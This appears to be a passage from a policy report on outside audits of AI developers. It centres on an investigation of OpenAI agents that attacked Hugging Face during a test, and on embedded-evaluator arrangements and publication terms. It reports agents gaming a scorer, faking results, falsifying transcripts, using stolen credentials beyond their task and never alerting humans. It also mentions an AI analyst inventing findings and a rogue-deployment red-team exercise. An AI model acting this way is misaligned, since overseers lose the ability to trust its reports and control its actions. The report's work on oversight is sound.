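| Questions | Seven, covering the models involved, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether ExploitGym itself contributed |
| Period | June 26 to July 13, but almost all the records dated from July 7 or later |
| Models | No queries to the internal research model behind about 95% of the activity; use of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was behind the rest, to analyse records |
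| Data | Records that OpenAI supplied, with no direct access to its systems |
| Staff | Conversations with nine OpenAI researchers |
| Payment | No fee, but free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000 |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |

OpenAI told the investigators that its own researchers couldn't use the main model either, because it had locked the model away after the incident. It gave the investigators free use of other models, a large contribution worth about as much as Brundage and colleagues estimate an entire audit would cost at their lowest level of assurance. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute.

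OpenAI allowed the published report to include 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property. The report opens by stating that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it. If OpenAI had cut something important and refused to let the investigators describe the cut, they would have had to disclose that in this opening statement. Readers still have to trust the investigators' judgement of what was important.

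### How more data changed the findings

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, which are records of an agent's actions and reasoning. They asked for more and got about 200 others, as well as 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, which arrived late on the last day. They wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions, and OpenAI invited them back.

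OpenAI had chosen those transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in. During the second visit, the investigators checked how complete the selection was by picking 100 messages at random from the board and looking in it for the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators traced only three of those to agents in the selection. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. The selection was therefore missing most of the relevant activity.

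For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search, for any agent that had used the board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author. They estimated that they now had slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board that week. They also learned for the first time that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. They would have missed this if the investigation had ended after two days, as planned.

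Other auditors could use the same check when a developer selects the evidence, as long as they have a second set of records to sample from. It wouldn't protect them if the developer had altered both sets.

### What the investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent assigned work to many of the others. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had received tasks that traced back to it. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the other agents.

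The investigators also found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The agents had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check how they got their answers. The usual explanation, which the technology news site The Decoder reported in July, was that they broke in to steal solutions to the test. But they had worked out how to generate the answer to any task days before the attack, within four hours of starting to work together, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the report. They could have passed by submitting those answers, because OpenAI wasn't checking how they got them. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* (2026) acknowledged that the site's coverage had given the wrong motive since the attack.

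The evidence on motive is less clear than that correction suggests. An AI model classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. It judged the scorer to be the main motive for about 60 and solutions or transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

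Agents faked results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. In their reasoning, the agents discussed fooling the scorer far more than deceiving people. They often acknowledged that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did.

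### What outside review added to OpenAI's account

OpenAI's report covers a longer period than METR and Redwood's investigation, and more of the company's own conduct. OpenAI's agents had been leaving each other messages since May. On June 27, staff responding to a security alert linked suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run, but advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 19, after the period that METR and Redwood examined, agents gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research systems. The outside investigators couldn't examine the company's response or this later break-in. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers, so its position differed from that of an outside auditor reporting to the public.

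The METR and Redwood report gives a much fuller account of the agents' behaviour than OpenAI's own report. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, cites it as the source for the numbers of agents and messages and for the finding about motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents had inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions to their tasks, which is closer to the earlier explanation. Forlini also notes that OpenAI left out the prompt it gave the agents and the real messages between them, some of which its staff had already shown at a conference. The outside report quotes many of those messages and describes the agents' instructions, which told them to use only one specified flaw and warned that they would fail if they used another method.

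The two reports also differ on some details. Wijk and colleagues write that on July 10 an agent found two working sets of Hugging Face login details, while OpenAI writes that an agent found 14 that day. Both figures could be right if, for example, the agent confirmed two of the 14 sets first. But the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and the terms of their investigation did not cover checking it.

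### What they could not determine

Because of the agreed scope, the investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, or whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone besides Hugging Face. Nor did they study whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour.

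The investigators were also unsure about some matters within their scope. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same time early on July 12. The investigators suspected that something outside the agents had shut them down, but did not know what. They therefore could not say whether the agents would eventually have fooled the scorer. They also could not rule out that agents had falsified transcripts too well for anyone to notice, or had altered the message board after gaining control of OpenAI's systems. They thought both unlikely, partly because they saw crude fakes but no intermediate steps toward a perfect one.

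The investigators' biggest problem was the amount of material. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents wrote well over a thousand pages. One overlooked a large amount of data when it made a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. During the attack, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators found no proof that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

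People could not have read all of this in six days. It would have been safer to have another developer's model analyse the same transcripts and compare the results, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential records. The two models could still have made the same mistakes, but a model that took no part in the attack may have been less likely to excuse it.

### The dispute over independence

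Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who writes about AI policy, argued that the terms prevented a truly independent investigation. Much in the report supports him. OpenAI set the period, supplied all the evidence and could cut the text. It also commented on the draft's structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made changes in response.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge some of this pressure. They write that METR depends on good relations with companies, and that they knew a report like theirs might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. This affected their decisions in drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They don't list those decisions, so readers can't tell how different the report would have been without this concern.

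The investigators considered OpenAI forthcoming and thought it had set an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them unredacted transcripts and let them return twice when they found gaps, and they published findings that embarrassed the company. As Platformer points out, no rule required OpenAI to make so much public. This openness is a good reason to trust what the investigators concluded about the agents. It doesn't answer Wildeford's objection, because OpenAI kept its own decisions out of the investigation, so the investigators could not ask, for instance, whether staff should have stopped the run on June 27.

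### METR's proposal for root-cause investigations

METR had made a broader proposal on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents misbehave and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Investigators would mainly look at what motives drove the behaviour and how training and the conditions of use produced those motives. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them.

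Six of the seven questions in the Hugging Face investigation closely resemble ones from METR's proposal, and OpenAI added the seventh, about ExploitGym. But the agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, which is the root cause METR wanted investigators to look for. OpenAI's partial explanation is that it had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and that some of this training took place while agents could already use an unauthorised message board. Training may therefore have rewarded the model for using the board.

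To test this explanation, investigators would need the training records, to see whether agents that used the board scored better. They would also need checkpoints from before and after the board appeared, and permission to run them on similar tasks. If only the later checkpoints looked for other agents to cheat with, that would support the explanation, though other changes in training could have had the same effect. Investigators could also give the final model solvable tasks, to see how much of the behaviour depended on the tasks being impossible.

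None of this is possible while OpenAI withholds the model. OpenAI had good reason to restrict a model that had just attacked another company. But because it kept the weights in encrypted storage, it could still let investigators run the model on an isolated network, with stronger containment than the original test had.

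## Auditors working inside the companies

Investigators from METR and Redwood arrived at OpenAI after the attack on Hugging Face had ended and had to reconstruct it from records the company supplied. An embedded evaluator is an auditor whose staff work inside the developer, with access to its internal systems and people. Such staff could watch a risky test while it runs and question the researchers in charge of it. Anthropic promised this kind of access in September 2026 and OpenAI quickly did the same, but the access OpenAI has agreed to so far is much narrower than what its own employees have.

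### The case for starting before release

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses in testing only the finished model. First, a model with the wrong goals could do serious damage while the company is still using it internally, for example by tampering with the training of its successor. Second, much of the danger depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use, and auditors can't judge those by testing the model. Third, a finished model may recognise that it is being tested.

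The Hugging Face incident is Apollo's main example. The attack happened during testing, so an audit just before release would have come too late. Embedded evaluators might not have prevented it either. OpenAI's staff had a warning on June 27 and let the test continue, and outsiders with the same access might have made the same mistake. To help, they would have had to interpret the evidence differently and take it to someone with the power to stop the test.

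In July, Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) had already argued that auditors should examine training itself. The paper is mainly about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities. Such a model is hardest to catch if people can't follow its reasoning and it misbehaves only when nobody would notice. An earlier checkpoint may be easier to catch. For example, a half-trained model might write openly that it is giving the answers its training rewards in order to keep its own goals. Later training might remove such remarks without changing the goals, and an auditor with access only to the finished model would never know the remarks had existed.

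Apollo wants auditors to test intermediate checkpoints, inspect the data and tasks used in training, and review how the developer responded to problems during training. That review may be the hardest of the three to replace with tests. A developer that notices alarming reasoning might add some training examples with more pleasant reasoning. Doing this once may do no harm, but doing it every time has much the same effect as training on the reasoning text directly. An auditor would need a record of those decisions to find out how often it happened.

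There is some evidence that a model's tendencies shift during training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a grader scores the results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that, in Apollo's joint work with OpenAI, models can increasingly favour what the grader prefers over what the user asked for as this training progresses. This doesn't show that finished models hide their goals. Apollo thinks scheming is much easier to detect during training, but says it is very uncertain about this. It also has an interest in the answer, because it plans to do these assessments.

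Auditors could do some of this work from outside the company. A developer could run an auditor's tests on its checkpoints and send back the transcripts, or share a redacted log of its training decisions. Working inside matters more when auditors need to read large amounts of sensitive data on the company's computers or ask staff why they made a decision.

### METR's trial at four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026, was a forerunner of these programmes because Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR study the models they were using internally. The study lasted about 20 working days, which was long enough to describe each company at one moment but too short to follow a large model through months of training.

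A separate exercise at Anthropic came closer to embedding. Wiblin (2026) describes a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside the company and was told to imagine being an evil version of Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment there without getting caught. In a rogue deployment, a model runs on the company's computers outside the company's control. Wiblin adds that current models were still very bad at key parts of the process, so they could not yet do meaningful damage.

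The exercise shows what auditors gain by working inside a company. Someone planning such an attack needs to know which systems the monitors watch, who reads the alerts and what happens next, and much of that is hard to learn from outside. The exercise also had a narrow goal, which helps explain why three weeks could be enough.

### The September pledges

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Amodei pledged employee-level access and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching promise on September 12. Altman promised "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

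These phrases leave a lot open, because employees differ in what they can access. A new sales recruit probably can't see training data, while a senior safety researcher may be able to see nearly everything. An open letter of September 18, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), is more exact. It asks for access equal to that of "highly privileged employees", meaning the senior staff who carry out comparable risk assessments. Auditors would have access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces, and could speak candidly with relevant staff one to one. Companies could still withhold sensitive data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

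More than 100 people signed the letter, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Some signatories work for Transluce and METR, which stood to gain from the access requested. The signatories also set conditions on independence, publication and protection from retaliation, and ask companies to embed several organisations with different expertise.

Even this standard leaves room for dispute, because the access is only for the purposes of the evaluation. If a company and an auditor agree on a narrow question, the company can withhold a good deal as irrelevant and still claim to meet the standard.

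The letter links to statements in favour of embedding by Elon Musk of SpaceX, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, as well as Amodei and Altman. It cites nobody from Meta. By early December 2026, Google, Meta and SpaceX did not appear to have published their own terms for embedded evaluators.

### Anthropic and Accenture

On the day of the letter, Anthropic announced the consultancy Accenture as its first partner. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work. Faculty will evaluate and red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards.

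Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. If they spread it evenly, that would be at least $400 million a year between them, about 27 times the $15 million that METR said it could use well in 2026. The money could pay for far more people than the field has now, but people can't quickly become experts in testing models for hidden goals.

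Anthropic promises embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's. They are supposed to watch models during training, follow decisions about how to build and deploy them, and speak directly to staff. The company also says that many details are unsettled and that no standards exist for what information such auditors should see. Before outsiders can check whether Anthropic is keeping this promise, it would have to say which models, records and meetings are open to Faculty, how many Faculty staff will work there, and for how long.

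The tasks Anthropic assigns to Faculty also mostly concern its models. The same announcement says embedded evaluators can verify whether a company keeps its safety commitments, which requires access to decisions and the people who made them. A team at Anthropic that only red-teamed models would be doing work that evaluators already do elsewhere. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work itself, though it says pooled or government funding would be better.

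### OpenAI's first four partners

On September 22, ten days after Altman's pledge, OpenAI published its priorities for outside audits. Constantin reports that OpenAI wanted several organisations to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. These auditors would look at training, evaluation, and internal and external deployment, and would check whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case and whether training rewarded deception. For tests of safeguards, however, OpenAI specified only grey-box access, which is less than its own researchers can have.

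OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the first partners. According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, each partner receives "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what its work requires. These can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

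The new terms are a real advance on the year before. OpenAI said in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that by default it gave outside testers models intended for the public. It offered deeper access, such as models with fewer safeguards, when an evaluation required it, and let several organisations read the models' reasoning. The new terms add access to training records and time inside the company's offices.

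The table compares the announced terms with the standard in the open letter.

| | Scope | Staff and time | Models and records | Contact with employees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee-level access, as the letter defines it | AI systems, serious incidents, and the company's training, deployment and safeguard practices | No limit specified | The same relevant systems, data and tools as senior risk staff | Candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff |
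| Faculty at Anthropic | Model evaluations, red-teaming, alignment, safeguards | Five-year investment, with many details unsettled | Comparable to an employee's, with many details unsettled | Direct conversations |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems | Approved employees; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with others |
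| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | The first phase covers that run only | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | No interviews listed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, raw reasoning text, selected evaluations, many transcripts, safety case documents | A point of contact; no interviews listed |

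**Apollo Research**'s *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that Apollo thinks a developer must be able to make: training did not reward the model for subverting its developers, strong tests found no tendency to do so, the model never tried it during internal use, and people would notice if its reasoning turned toward subversion. The OpenAI pilot is organised around these claims. An auditor needs different evidence to check them, such as training data for the first and records of real internal use for the third.

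**METR** will study a narrower subject with more freedom. It will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run to date for failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. Within the agreed limits, METR decides what to look for and can follow up with new experiments. This arrangement suits claims about that run, but the results won't necessarily apply to models that OpenAI trains differently. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a further test of OpenAI's monitoring.

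**Transluce** will check the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking in its models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will use at least one model that exists only inside the company and may run some of their own tests. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It plans a fuller assessment after the pilot, in early 2027, but the details are not final.

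**Goodfire** is harder to call an auditor. It specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will use its own software to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models. Its findings will go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to make the models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It could be very useful to OpenAI, but an audit is meant to let outsiders judge the company's claims. Of the four announcements, Goodfire's is the most clearly about access to model internals, which Apollo has argued auditors need.

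### Approved employees and no Slack

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees. Under Apollo's terms, OpenAI approves certain employees in advance. If any other employee approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance.

OpenAI has some reason for a list, since it lets busy staff limit interruptions and keeps auditors from hearing about secret projects unrelated to their work. But a worried employee who isn't on the list can't speak to Apollo in confidence, and an auditor would most want to hear from that person. OpenAI told NPR that auditors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. This does little for an employee whose concern nobody outside the company has heard of, because the auditor wouldn't know to ask for them.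 OpenAI could instead let any employee speak to an auditor in private, and rely on the auditor's duty of confidentiality to protect its secrets.

Von Arx also objected that nobody had access to Slack, the messaging service OpenAI's staff use. Formal documents often contain only the final decision, while messages might show who disagreed, what the team considered and whether anyone took a warning seriously. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, an auditor could use them to see what staff knew on June 27 and why they let the test continue.

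An audit does not need full access to Slack, which also holds personal conversations, legal advice and plans for unrelated products. Not every employee sees every channel either. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to open the channels of the teams under audit, remove only specific kinds of message, and tell the auditor how many it removed. Without any messages, the auditor depends on documents that staff wrote knowing that others would read them, and on conversations with people OpenAI has approved.

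OpenAI replied to the critics that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside experts, said the company was already giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A gradual approach is defensible. Apollo itself proposed in July that developers start with small pilots, because auditors can't learn to inspect training runs until they can see one. But apart from Transluce's planned follow-up, OpenAI has given little indication of when access will grow or what an auditor must do to earn it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had warned in September that embedding might "not amount to much" if auditors lacked access or resources, or if companies gave their findings little weight.

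### The dispute over Apollo's scope

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo said OpenAI was giving it less than it had expected. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as saying OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" the company had intended to give. He said discussions were continuing and that he was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence them.

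Chen and Meinke could be describing the same offer. Chen's word "initial" suggests that OpenAI planned to start with one part and perhaps add more, while Meinke may have seen no firm commitment to anything further. Apollo's July proposal recommends such a start, and suggests that a pilot could use only the training data between two nearby checkpoints whose behaviour differs markedly. Such a pilot would reveal little of the developer's method.

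A narrow start helps develop techniques but is a poor basis for the conclusions this pilot is supposed to reach. Apollo might be able to tell whether one part of one model's training rewarded subversion. It could not rule out that another part did, and it would learn nothing about whether models had attempted subversion during internal use. Nightingale's researchers similarly wrote in a memo that the access is insufficient to assess the claims in Apollo's scope. Nightingale is Von Arx's group, so the memo is not a second, independent source of criticism.

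The pilot lasts about 17 weeks, so if OpenAI took six of them to widen the scope, Apollo would have 11 left for the remaining claims. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, presumably because some access was better than none, and a future auditor may face the same choice.

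### The risk of getting too close

Maurice Chiodo and Lilian Edwards, a British scholar of technology law, worry that auditors who share an office with a company's staff will become reluctant to criticise them. An auditor who has lunch with a safety team every day may come to like its members and trust their judgement. The auditor may also start to see the company's usual methods as the only practical ones, which is harder to notice than friendship. Chiodo believes auditors need access to people more than to documents, so his approach can't entirely avoid this risk.

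The little evidence from 2026 is mixed. Apollo had worked with OpenAI for more than a year when it complained publicly about the pilot, so a long relationship did not keep it quiet. However, its complaint was about its own access, which is easier to make than telling people in the same office that their work is careless. METR and Redwood's investigators were also willing to embarrass OpenAI after working in its offices. The pressure they acknowledged came from METR's need for good relations with developers, and would have existed even if they had worked remotely.

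These visits were short, and closeness probably takes longer to develop. It is more likely to become a problem at Anthropic if Faculty's staff stay there for several years.

One remedy is to limit how long each person stays. Very short stays are inefficient because auditors need time to learn a company's systems. If a newcomer needs three weeks to become useful, that takes up half of a six-week stay but only about 12% of a six-month one. Rotating people every six months or so would therefore lose fairly little working time, provided the auditing organization has enough staff to replace them.

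Having several auditors at each company, as the open letter requests, could also help, because they are unlikely to all form the same attachments. The letter calls for them to be free to say where they disagree with each other and with the company's employees. It also calls for protection from retaliation and for funding that continues after an unflattering report, which address an auditor's fear of losing work but not its staff's reluctance to upset people they like.

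OpenAI's published protocols include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which generally make people wait before moving between organisations whose interests conflict. An auditor who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be lenient with it. OpenAI also reviews and approves the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are legitimate grounds, but a developer could also use them to keep out a known critic. Transluce has promised to disclose which requests for access OpenAI declines, and auditors could also disclose when a developer rejects their staff.

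Auditors can also give the final judgement to a colleague who has not worked in the office or met the company's staff. This colleague could read the evidence and decide whether it supports the embedded team's conclusions. Security rules make this harder, because much of the evidence can't leave the building. The developer would have to let the colleague in for a few days at the end to read the files without their authors present.

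## What auditors may publish about their findings and their access

The rules that keep evidence on a developer's premises also limit what an auditor can tell the public. The auditor's contract with the developer usually sets out what the auditor may publish, what the developer may remove, and whether the auditor may say that anything is missing.

### Four separate freedoms

An auditor needs permission to publish its conclusion, publish the evidence for it, describe the access it received or was refused, and say when redactions have changed what readers can judge. Permission to discuss access and redactions, rather than the findings, is called meta-transparency.

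A developer can allow an auditor to publish only its conclusion. Suppose an auditor asks for the records of ten training runs and the developer provides seven. The auditor finds a fault in two of the seven, considers both minor, and concludes that the risk is low. Before publication, the developer removes the description of one fault.

| The auditor may publish | What readers learn from it |
|---|---|
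| Its conclusion | The auditor thinks the risk is low |
| Its evidence, after the developer's cut | One run had a fault, which readers may consider more serious than the auditor did |
| Its access | The auditor saw seven of the ten runs it asked for |
| The effect of redactions | The developer removed a second fault from the report |

If the auditor could publish only its conclusion, its report would read the same as one by an auditor who had seen all ten runs and found nothing wrong.

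Developers sometimes have good reason to withhold evidence, because it can contain trade secrets or help attackers. They have much less reason to stop an auditor from saying that it saw seven out of ten runs, because that is of no use to a rival. OpenAI accepted this in the Hugging Face investigation, where it could not redact the general scope and terms. If a developer refuses to share a file about a project that nobody outside the company knows about, the auditor could still describe the file in general terms.

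Auditors don't agree on how to judge evidence about the risk of losing control of AI, so readers can't rely on an auditor's conclusion alone. Cotra argues that people can't develop safety standards if they have to rely on opaque judgement, and therefore wants companies to publish the evidence about risk as well as the verdicts.

### The October negotiations

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised auditors editorial freedom in September 2026. According to Reuters, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. Amodei's wording covers conclusions more clearly than evidence, so a company could let an auditor publish every key finding but remove most of the supporting evidence.

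On October 13, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had privately sought significant control over what auditors could publish, because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Its sources were two unnamed people who knew about the talks. Both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). By October 8, Anthropic's talks with some auditors seemed to have progressed, one of the two people said. Stan mentions no similar change at OpenAI.

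Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its work with auditors. It said that auditors it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms until those firms knew its models better. OpenAI denied asking to approve entire reports. It said that it normally removed confidential details and let auditors disclose large cuts.

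Neither company denied that it could limit what auditors published. Anthropic reasonably argues that newcomers are more likely to misunderstand a model or fail to recognise a secret, but it could point out mistakes in a draft and remove any secrets. A right to approve the whole report also lets it block conclusions it dislikes, and new firms are probably the least able to resist this.

The word "large" weakens OpenAI's answer, because a developer could leave readers with a completely different impression by cutting a single number, such as how often a model tried to disable its monitoring. Auditors should be able to disclose any cut that matters to a conclusion, however short.

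Stan also describes a contract seen by Reuters, which states that developers already using it let auditors publish confidential details without the company's consent. That would be a broader right than METR had in its autumn reviews of Anthropic. This claim is hard to reconcile with what the two sources said, and Stan does not name the developers.

Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun receiving "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it could not publish everything itself, because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". It would instead let auditors see that material and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. But an auditor's evidence is often information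 about training and computing power, so the exception for commercially sensitive material could cover much of what an auditor would want to show.

### One employee's remark in the OpenAI pilot

In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo Research can publish what its auditors learn from employees if OpenAI formally confirms it or if Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an approved employee mentions that nobody read a monitoring system's alerts for a week during a large training run. This is directly relevant to one of the claims Apollo wants to check, that people would notice if a model's reasoning became subversive.

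If OpenAI attests to the lapse, Apollo can report it, and OpenAI can hardly dispute it later. The attestation could still be vague, with "a short gap in review" in place of "seven days without review", so Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm a specific sentence. Apollo should also state that the finding relies on OpenAI's attestation, because readers might otherwise assume that Apollo had checked the records.

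Apollo could also try to confirm the lapse independently. The pilot gives it access to monitoring systems, where it might find that the system raised 300 alerts that week and nobody opened any. The finding would no longer depend on the employee's memory or on OpenAI's agreement. The records might also show that the gap lasted nine days, or that one of the alerts was serious. But if Apollo requested only that week's records, OpenAI could infer that somebody had talked. Apollo could protect the employee by asking for two months of records.

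OpenAI might decline to attest because the employee was wrong, because confirming the lapse would reveal something confidential, or because the lapse was embarrassing. If Apollo can't find the records either, it can't publish the lapse as a finding. How much readers learn then depends on whether Apollo may report the refusal. A sentence such as "We asked OpenAI to confirm one claim about its monitoring, and it declined" contains no secret, and it would give readers reason to treat a favourable conclusion with more care. Without it, they would read the same report as if the employee had never mentioned the problem. Apollo could still refuse to endorse OpenAI's monitoring, but it could not fully explain why.

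The rule sensibly protects against publishing rumours, just as newspapers look for a second source before they print what one employee told them. But a newspaper can look for that source anywhere, while Apollo must rely on OpenAI's confirmation or on records that OpenAI controls.

### What METR could say about Anthropic

METR's two autumn examinations of Anthropic show how publication terms work in practice, because METR described the terms each time.

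On October 20, Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the claims about misalignment in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

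Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, and did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes to their wording and methodology after the company commented, but changed none of their conclusions.

Readers still did not see all the evidence. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked from the internal version of the Risk Report, and examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They could tell readers this, which made the review more informative than a simple verdict, but readers cannot judge the examples for themselves. The reviewers also called their review relatively lightweight and explained that they had started it before Anthropic's October announcement, without the access the announcement described.

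The assessment METR published on November 5 went much deeper. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that a small team spent 11 weeks on it and interviewed about 15 employees. The team saw performance data for released and unreleased models, staff surveys, and figures on staffing and computing power. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

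METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

This time METR mentions Anthropic's right to redact non-public information, but no veto. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on them. It did so in the opening paragraph, reporting that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed.

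METR therefore had more freedom to discuss redactions in November than in most earlier work of this kind, but Anthropic removed far more than it had in October. These facts are probably connected, because an auditor with deeper access sees more trade secrets, which gives the developer more reason to cut the report. If developers respond to every increase in access this way, auditors will learn more but be able to tell their readers little more than before.

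The missing evidence matters because the public evidence fits very different conclusions. According to Lorica, the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes models from other developers. An acceleration of 1.1 would mean that little has changed, while 2.9 would mean that Anthropic makes in one year the progress that previously took nearly three.

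METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Readers therefore can't tell which bottlenecks METR considered or how it ruled them out. They especially need these details for a negative finding, because its reliability depends on how thorough the search was.

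Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than the one it could publish. That may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. The unpublished evidence may therefore not all support the same conclusion.

#### A factor just below two

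On November 5, METR published a separate review of what Anthropic's August Risk Report had said about automated research. METR had received a private version of the report and other internal data. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes a difference between the private and public versions that an outsider could not have known about.

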